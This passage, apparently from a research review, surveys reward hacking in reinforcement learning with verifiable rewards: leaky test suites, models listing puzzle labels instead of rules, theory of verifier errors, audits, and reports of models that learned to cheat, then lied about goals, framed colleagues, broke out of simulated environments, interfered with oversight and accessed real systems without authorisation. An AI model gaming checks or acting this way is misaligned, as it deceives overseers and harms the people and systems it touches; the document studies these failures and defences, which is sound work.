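Countdown-Code gives the model an obvious way to cheat, but many real test suites have only gaps like the one that lets `second_largest` pass. Rajan found such gaps by asking AI models to write patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the original fix. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4% of 49 repair tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the number of gaps an audit finds depends heavily on the model used.

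Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such gaps harm training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the standard for answering it before seeing the results. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks in two groups of runs, with five random seeds and 400 steps each. One group was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang also used the larger set to score both groups on tasks they had not trained on.

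The models trained on the larger test sets finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable. But the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only that number would have overestimated the model.

The leaky tests also rewarded programs with real mistakes. Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong, while the rest failed because of faults in the larger set, invalid inputs or similar problems. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. GRPO helps explain why the share did not grow. If a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update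 does not favor the wrong one. All the positive advantage goes to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups that contained a pass.

The share of accepted errors also did not grow in two other small models, even in runs of 800 steps. Together with the SWE-Gym result, this suggests that accidental gaps in tests may do little harm in short training runs, although other kinds of accepted error can make training collapse. Neither study rules out harm in longer runs. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, and the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a project that reported better benchmark scores after strengthening the tests on thousands of repair tasks, though with only one run per version.

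### Hidden tests, isolation and fuzzing

Hiding the tests prevents a model from editing them or copying their expected answers. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored that performance and stopped the editing, though models could still write code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

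Hidden tests do not catch every wrong program. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem. Adding more tests can introduce new errors. When Rajan asked an AI model to write tests that would block known hacks, 61.9% of the tests rejected the original, correct fix. Running each new test on that fix first filters out these tests, but those that remain may still reject a different correct fix.

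Isolating the verifier protects it from the agent. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), for example, the verifier runs in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files, so nothing the agent did to its own container can affect the result directly. But the submitted code still has to run, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench relies on test results from a container that the patch can alter. Information can also leak to the agent. The Qwen team had deleted later changes from project histories and cut off internet access where tasks didn't need it, but agents still found shortcuts. Isolation also wouldn't prevent cases like `second_largest`, where the code doesn't interfere with anything.

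A developer can also test the verifier for flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a standard way to find software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The developer gives the verifier answers that are known to be right or wrong and looks for wrong ones that pass. The wrong answers include programs that hard-code the visible tests, print the expected output without returning it, or loop forever.

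In one experiment, a deliberately weak code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return its answer, not only print it, reduced the number to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. The experiment included no correct programs, so it didn't test whether the stricter verifier would reject them. In a separate test, a strict verifier accepted all four correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones.

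Ray planted the bugs and chose the kinds of wrong answer, so these results show that fuzzing finds mistakes its designer has thought of. A model in training may find others. Zhang's audit avoids some of this problem by using the model's own mistakes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The audit needs a second, better test suite, and 16 samples can miss rare errors. Programs written during training exposed gaps in the tests for 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

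## Train puzzles: answers that pass without solving

The leaky tests in the previous section missed errors because they left out certain inputs. A verifier can also fail to check part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles where the model is supposed to give a general rule, but the verifier also accepts a list of the examples in the question.

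### A rule and a list

Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that accounts for the labels. The smallest example has two trains:

```
has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).    eastbound(train0).
has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).   westbound(train1).
```

A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

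```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

But this answer also passes:

```
eastbound(train0).   westbound(train1).
```

The verifier accepts an answer that only repeats the labels, although the prompt requires a minimal rule that captures a pattern in the trains' attributes. It tests only whether an answer gives every train the right label. Comparing answers word for word with a reference rule would reject equivalent rules that are worded differently.

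Helff and colleagues detect lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. For example, `train0` might become `t1`, `train1` become `t2`, and the cars become `c1` and `c2`, while red and blue stay the same. The rule still works because `t1` has a red car, but the list fails because it contains nothing about `t1`. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

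Some shortcuts look like rules, such as GPT-5's answer to one puzzle that a train is eastbound if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the list. Renaming catches this too, but it would not catch an answer that described every eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars, since renaming doesn't change those words.

### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The models they classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3, took no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, all the models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones.

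One small model, GPT-5-nano, accounts for 368 of these roughly 500 shortcuts. On the hardest 250 puzzles, it gave a shortcut 184 times and a real rule about 3% of the time. GPT-5-mini also gave more shortcuts as the puzzles got harder, but the totals mostly reflect GPT-5-nano's attempts at puzzles that were too hard for it.

The comparison between model families is weak evidence about RLVR. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones were trained with RLVR. Ai2 has published its training method, and its 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models took no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13.

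The pattern is weaker still on the team's online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, where 30 of the 56 entries, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, have no shortcuts. Every entry with more than 13 shortcuts is an OpenAI model, which suggests the cause is something in how OpenAI trained those models rather than RLVR in general. More reasoning effort doesn't always mean more shortcuts. GPT-5-nano took 70, 368 and 325 at low, medium and high effort, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11.

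### Changing only the verifier

A training experiment gives much better evidence. Helff and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after preference training and trained two copies on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each, using Ai2's standard RLVR set-up. One copy earned reward for getting the original labels right, and the other only if its answer also worked after renaming.

The team scored both copies out of 10 on both checks. In the run rewarded for labels alone, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

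GPT-5-mini and Ministral differ in size, training data, reasoning effort and many other ways, any of which could explain why only one of them writes lists. The two Olmo runs started from the same weights and used the same puzzles and algorithm, so the difference in reward is by far the most likely cause of the gap. RLVR with this particular check taught Olmo to write lists, which fits the finding that the released Olmo 3 models, trained with RLVR on other tasks, took no shortcuts.

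The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, and it can't show where OpenAI's models learned this behavior. The remedy also depends on knowing that a train's name is irrelevant to the rule. Most tasks have no equally simple transformation that keeps correct answers correct and makes wrong ones fail.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out a general theory of this kind of failure. They divide a policy's responses into three groups: correct responses, with probability $p_G$; accepted errors, with probability $p_H$; and rejected responses, with probability $p_N$. In the train puzzles, these are real rules, lists, and answers that mislabel a train. The average reward is

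$$p = p_G + p_H,$$

and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is $q = p_H/p$.

Here is an invented example of a policy before and after some training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 45% |
| Accepted errors | 5% | 40% |
| Rejected | 45% | 15% |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Share of accepted responses that are wrong | 9% | 47% |

Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

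$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted ones are wrong. Correctness falls exactly when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$.

A rising share of errors among accepted responses does not by itself show that the policy has become worse at the task. If correct responses had gone from 50% to 60% of all responses and accepted errors from 5% to 20%, the share of accepted responses that were wrong would have risen from 9% to 25%, but the policy would still have become better at the task.

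### Why accepted errors grow

The verifier gives correct responses and accepted errors the same reward, so it is not obvious why one should grow faster. Moya and colleagues trace the difference to the policy's weights. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the three groups. Each one is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that group's probability fastest, in proportional terms. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then

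$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The term with $q$ is called hack bias. It is never negative, and for fixed gradients it grows with the share of accepted errors. These errors contribute more to the update when the policy makes them more often.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For instance, rewarding real rules might teach a policy to match the given labels exactly, which could help it write lists more than it helps it write rules. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it works against accepted errors.

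Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The leakage is then $-1$ and the hack bias is $2q$, so accepted errors gain on correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. If the policy starts at 50% correct and 5% accepted errors, the bracket is about $-0.82$, and correct responses would pull further ahead. The change in the table therefore could not begin with this simple policy. In general, an error that starts out rare can gain on correct responses only if leakage is positive or only slightly negative.

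In a simulation with a small neural network, the change in correctness depended on the initial share of accepted responses that were wrong. Correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and later fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the full record of a training run, including every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, whether the policy makes errors that the checker accepts.

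In the train puzzles, the lists would have been correct answers if the developer had wanted only the labels. Training would have gone the same way, because neither the policy nor the verifier uses information about what the developer wanted. A program that reads only the record must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases, and it is wrong in one of them.

The same reasoning shows that no fix is guaranteed to work. However the accepted responses divide into correct ones and errors, swapping the two groups leaves the record unchanged. But an update that reduced errors without reducing correct responses would now reduce correct responses without reducing errors. A KL penalty has the same problem because it limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. If the KL divergence from the starting model is at most 0.02, the probability of accepted errors can change by at most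 $\sqrt{0.02/2}$, or 10 percentage points. This limit is reassuring only if the starting model rarely made those errors.

The theorems are worst-case results. A person who reads a list of trains and knows what the puzzle asked for will see the problem at once, and the renaming test catches it automatically. Both methods use knowledge about the task that the verifier's verdicts don't contain, and the theorems show that some such knowledge is necessary.

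### Auditing accepted responses

One way to add this knowledge is to audit some of the accepted responses by independently checking whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use these audits to estimate the change to the weights that would make accepted errors less likely. They remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate and add the rest to the ordinary update. Because this correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

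They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a lookup table in the prompt. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The results table gives averages over five runs of GRPO.

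| | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run. A simpler correction that did not protect the acceptance rate improved more slowly but finished just as well, with 98.4% correct under full auditing. The information from the audits seems to matter more than exactly how it is used.

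This was an easy test for audits. The team had taught the model the hack beforehand, copying the hint was the obvious way to cheat, and the audits were never wrong. The audited responses were also chosen at random, so any accepted error could be checked. If auditors never look at a certain kind of response, errors in those responses can keep becoming more common.

The theory assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training, but developers often add tests or change the mix of prompts. It also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, which rule-based mathematics checkers don't. If a verifier rejects some correct responses, those responses can become less common along with accepted errors, so correctness is no longer guaranteed to improve.

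### Random errors and systematic ones

Other experiments make verifier errors look much less dangerous. Random errors scale the average gradient by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) identifies as Youden's index, a standard measure of how informative a test is. Training should move in the right direction as long as this factor is positive.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python tasks in MBPP and deliberately corrupted some of the test results. When they reversed all the results for a group of responses 20% of the time, the model's final score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score after training with uncorrupted results. At 30% the score was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it was substantially lower. Because each setting had only a few runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

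Reversing a whole group's results changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $1-2\epsilon$ times the true one, or still 60% of it when $\epsilon$ is 20%. Reversing individual responses' results did more harm. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 without errors.

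Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, and they point out that this doesn't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. The policy can't learn to cause random errors the way it can learn to write a list that passes without solving the puzzle. When they instead used language models to predict the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

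*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly by training small models to add and subtract decimals, with particular mistakes built into an otherwise exact verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did systematic rejections of correct answers, even when extreme. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, while Olmo 3 added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

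Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one run, the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", and in another, any response containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, respectively, compared with 85.6% for an exact verifier. A response can begin with "Certainly" and still reason correctly, so the policy kept most of its skill, but the reward gave it little signal to improve once nearly everything passed. Rewarding "python" led the policy to write code it couldn't run and then make up the output.

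Egashira and colleagues predict which will happen by averaging the advantages that all responses containing the trigger would have had under an exact verifier. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually died out.

The verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide to training results. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau. Accepting them on only one side produced strictly fewer errors but worse results, because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

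Using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, which fits the finding that partial audits can help a lot. The "python" run needed the exact verifier on every second step to avoid collapse.

### Errors shared across prompts

Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with leaky tests showed that even systematic errors don't always grow. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that the outcome depends partly on how many prompts have checks that the same wrong answer can pass.

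One set of weights handles every prompt, so rewarding an answer on one prompt also makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Suppose the policy passes 55% of the time and gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and that an update from one prompt affects all prompts equally. If the checker accepts that answer on a quarter of the prompts, the upward push is proportional to $0.25\times0.45\approx0.11$ and the downward push to $0.75\times0.55\approx0.41$, so the answer becomes rarer. If the checker accepts it on every prompt, there is no downward push. In this simplified case, the answer becomes more common when the fraction of prompts on which it is accepted is larger than the policy's pass rate.

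Li and colleagues tested the idea with a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each one, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number, so its error rate was always the same. Before training, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. When each multiplication had its own wrong number, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average, though the result varied a lot from run to run. With larger training steps, the shared error grew by 60 percentage points. When the team gave every multiplication its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong number made almost no difference.

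This affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong numbers for each multiplication, one unique to that problem and one shared by all of them. Removing the shared number eliminated 64 errors, and so did removing all the unique ones, so the two repairs would have looked equal by error count. But removing the shared number left the network 8 points more accurate than removing the unique ones, or 38 points with larger training steps.

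Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree. The gaps in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, while rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code worked on every task. Listing the trains also works on every puzzle, although the list is different each time. So far this is only a hypothesis. The network had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers. Errors counted as shared only if they were exactly the same number, and with some step sizes even the unshared errors grew. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model.

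## Anthropic: reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

In the cases described so far, a flawed check led a model to do the rewarded task badly or dishonestly. Khalifa and colleagues saw hacking spread a little further when models that had learned to rewrite tests also hard-coded answers to ordinary programming problems. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a much larger change. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also lied about its goals and cooperated with hackers.

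### Teaching a model to cheat

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. A model may take a long time to find a hack by itself, so they first gave a pretrained model the knowledge it needed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They explain that Anthropic did this in two ways:

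- In the prompted version, the system prompt described the hacks during reinforcement learning.
- In the document version, the model first trained on artificial articles, blog posts and research papers about the hacks. The prompts in reinforcement learning then left them out.

Anthropic then trained the model on programming environments it had used to develop Claude. These were vulnerable to familiar hacks, such as ending a program before any test runs. Once the model was hacking regularly, the team tested it in situations unrelated to passing tests.

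CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, a supposed hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it planted a backdoor. The model declined because, according to its written reasoning, the risk of being caught was too high. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes another case, in which the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers. It then told the user that it wanted to help people, although it had not been trained to deceive.

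The usual name for this is emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers don't want it to have, and the misalignment is emergent if narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out many others. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, all of Anthropic's misalignment measures rose sharply exactly when the model learned to hack. This timing makes it less likely that a long period of reinforcement learning alone was the cause.

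Anthropic also tried to fix the model with RLHF. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks. The preference training had corrected its behaviour only in situations like those the training covered.

### How much misalignment rose

Two replications with open models give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on the 103 short problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task. The prompt hinted at the hacks, and the models ended up hacking nearly every time.

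The team then averaged ten misalignment scores. Eight came from conversations in which one model probed the trained model and a judge rated the results, and two came from staged workplace scenarios. The five hacking runs finished with averages between 0.25 and 0.36. Scores rose as hacking began and did not rise in runs that never learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues got weaker results. They trained Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems and averaged the results of six misalignment tests. The Olmo models reached the highest averages in the document version. In one test, the model played a trading assistant that could gain influence by making up a violation and accusing a human colleague of it.

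| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment in the first run came from this test. If the model had invented no accusations, the run's average would have been 2.0%. The 7B model's average also rose slightly in a comparison run where hacking was impossible, so hacking may not explain all of the increase. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack in the prompted version but became hardly any more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that they could produce hacking consistently but misalignment only inconsistently.

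### Permission to hack

Closing every loophole in a training environment is hard, so MacDiarmid and colleagues tried presenting hacking to the model as acceptable. In this method, called inoculation prompting, they added a line to the prompt during training that permitted hacking, and removed it afterwards. In their version, Jose and Stastny told the model that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

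Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method for training by imitation, where it is easier to see why it might work. Imitation makes an example response more likely, and the updates shrink as the response becomes more probable. For a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, the gradient for the example response's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the response's probability. Suppose a model would write a certain hack 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when asked for it. The gradient is 0.98 under the ordinary prompt and 0.20 when the prompt asks for the hack, so the model learns less from the example in the second case.

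Wichers and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2-7B only on Python solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. The inoculation prompts asked for that kind of code. When given an ordinary prompt afterwards, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than one trained without these prompts. With two of the four prompts, it did better than the model had before this training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt was not enough.

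Smaller updates can't fully explain Anthropic's result, because its models still learned to hack. The Decoder gives another explanation. Much of the text that models learn from presumably connects cheating with dishonesty and malice. If a model earns reward for doing something the prompt forbids, training strengthens a tendency to do forbidden things. If the prompt permits the same hack, using it is just following instructions. As this explanation predicts, strict warnings against hacking produced the most misalignment in Anthropic's experiments, and permission greatly reduced it.

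Jose and Stastny found the same benefit. Models trained with permission to hack still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but their models were often only slightly misaligned, which left less for permission to prevent. Anthropic already uses the method when training Claude, in case it fails to detect some hacks.

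### Limits of permission

The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model to praise users' correct answers to mathematics problems, which also taught it to agree with wrong ones. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

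A developer might prefer to give permission for reward hacking only once, before reinforcement learning, so that it also covers later training. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model seemed convinced, since it defended hacking in debates and approved of its own hacks when it reviewed them.

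But when they trained this model to hack, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any of the five ordinary hacking runs. The documents may have strengthened the model's association between hacking and bad behaviour by discussing the two so often. So how a model describes hacking is a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

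Permission may also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones can have this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples.

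Inoculation prompts had a similar effect. Models trained with them behaved well on general questions, but became misaligned again when given system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even ones that meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own responses or when the examples included written reasoning. RLVR usually involves both, so this result is a weaker objection to Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting than to the technique in general. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested only training by imitation, and neither change removed the problem completely.

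### Training Claude on 80 hackable environments

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a test.

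Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. To see what such environments could do without its usual protections, the company trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of them from its own collection. For each one, either a model had hacked it in a real training run or reviewers had found it hackable.

The resulting model tried hard to get high scores. Its hacking rate rose from 37% to 97% when a task had no honest solution. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, it broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Like the 2025 model, it sometimes interfered with human oversight.

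The model behaved almost normally where nothing suggested a grader or a score. An automated audit rated its overall alignment slightly better than before the training. It did not seem to plan for reward beyond the current task, and when asked to assess its own hacks from outside the task, it correctly identified them as hacks. Its lapses on harmful requests may overstate the risk from a finished model, because this one had not had the usual training to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards.

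Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the checkpoint from before the hacking training and on several public Claude models. None behaved as badly. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint is strong evidence that the hacking training caused the change, since both models started from the same weights. The public models provide weaker evidence because their training differed in many ways.

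### The rollback and the environment review

Anthropic had already found a milder form of the problem in a real training run. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The habit had spread from training prompts that did include a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

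By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged problems, but people had to decide what to do about each one. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required repaired environments to pass review again before it used them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

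That figure doesn't mean that over 10% of the environments rewarded cheating. Anthropic counted several kinds of defect together and gave no breakdown:

- A hackable environment gives reward for a response that doesn't do the task.
- A broken environment contains a task that can't be completed as written, for example because a test contradicts the instructions.
- A misconfigured environment has a fault in its set-up. Faults of this kind had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning by accident, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

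A broken environment can be harmless if it gives every response the same reward, because GRPO would then learn nothing from it. It becomes dangerous if it is also hackable, because cheating is the only way to earn reward. The Opus model's 97% hacking rate on impossible tasks suggests how strong this incentive can be. Gabor and colleagues' coding agents also cheated much more often when the tests were faulty.

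The new process still let some bad environments through. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that OpenAI had similarly paused some training for two weeks after its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

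### GRAFT: learning hacks in removable parameters

If the reward is lowered whenever a detector finds a hack, training favours the hacks it misses, because those still earn full reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the reward unchanged and controlling which weights each response updates. The method is called GRAFT, for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning.

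They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete later. Training then works as follows:

- If the detector flags a response as a hack, only the neurons due for deletion learn from it, and their update is twice as large as usual.
- If the detector doesn't flag a response, both groups learn from it.
- In separate practice on tasks believed to be free of hacks, the team switches off the neurons due for deletion and trains only the ones to keep.

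After training, the team removes only the neurons due for deletion. The detector never affects the reward, so the policy doesn't earn more reward by avoiding detection.

GRAFT also changes GRPO's baseline by leaving detected hacks out of the mean. Suppose a group contains one honest right answer, two wrong answers and one detected hack, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The ordinary mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The neurons that will be kept aren't trained on the hack, and the other three advantages would sum to $-1$. Without the hack, the mean is 1/3. Still dividing by 0.5, GRAFT gives the right answer $+1.33$ and each wrong answer $-0.67$, so the three sum to zero.

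Ward and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code. The model had first gone through the same preliminary fine-tuning that had made models prone to hacking. The detector caught every attempt to replace the test with one that always passed. It missed two other hacks, which were removing the rule against reusing numbers and changing the problem to an easier one.

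A penalty for detected hacks eliminated the first kind, but the model learned to remove the rule in about 26% of responses, and it would have seemed honest to anyone relying on the detector. GRAFT's model hacked in up to 38% of responses during training and almost never after the deletion. Its success rate on a version of the task where hacking was impossible also rose by about 16 percentage points. When both groups of neurons learned from every response, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the method depends on the detector's classifications and not just on removing neurons.

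GRAFT also prevented hacks that the detector missed, though the reason is less clear. In Countdown-Code, this may be because the model could already earn full reward with the easy hack, and the other kinds never became common during training. That can't explain the results in some of the team's six toy environments, where a 135-million-parameter model kept using undetected hacks throughout training. In one of them, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the detector missed "indeed". With penalties, the model learned to say "A banana is indeed yellow." GRAFT reduced the use of both words. Ward and colleagues suggest that the removable neurons may learn features that different hacks share, but they call their evidence for this weak.

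They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When explicitly prompted to hack, the model trained with GRAFT produced no hacks on 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on attempts without hacks hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods produced few hacks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. This experiment used one training run per method.

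Deleting neurons can also remove useful skills. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task. It can fail completely if the model produces only hacks, because there are no honest responses to learn from. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters on tasks with a single response, and the team chose detectors with simple gaps that made penalties fail. GRAFT therefore looks promising when a detector has known gaps, but the experiments don't show how often developers would be better off using it.

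### Deliberate exposure and ordinary training

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model documents or hints to help it find hacks, which may have taught it other misaligned behaviour as well as cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of their four models more misaligned. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, have since learned a wide range of hacks from reinforcement learning without such documents or hints. Both cheated often, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero. Models can therefore learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned, although differences between the models and their environments may also explain these low scores.

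The Opus experiment was more realistic in one way, because its 80 environments all came from Anthropic's own training work. But all of them were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged "over 10%" of the environments in its production mix, counting flaws of every kind. Ordinary training also includes exercises in good behaviour, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce hacking and the pursuit of reward. The experiment is good evidence of what concentrated hacking can do, but it doesn't measure how much harm a few bad environments do in a normal run.

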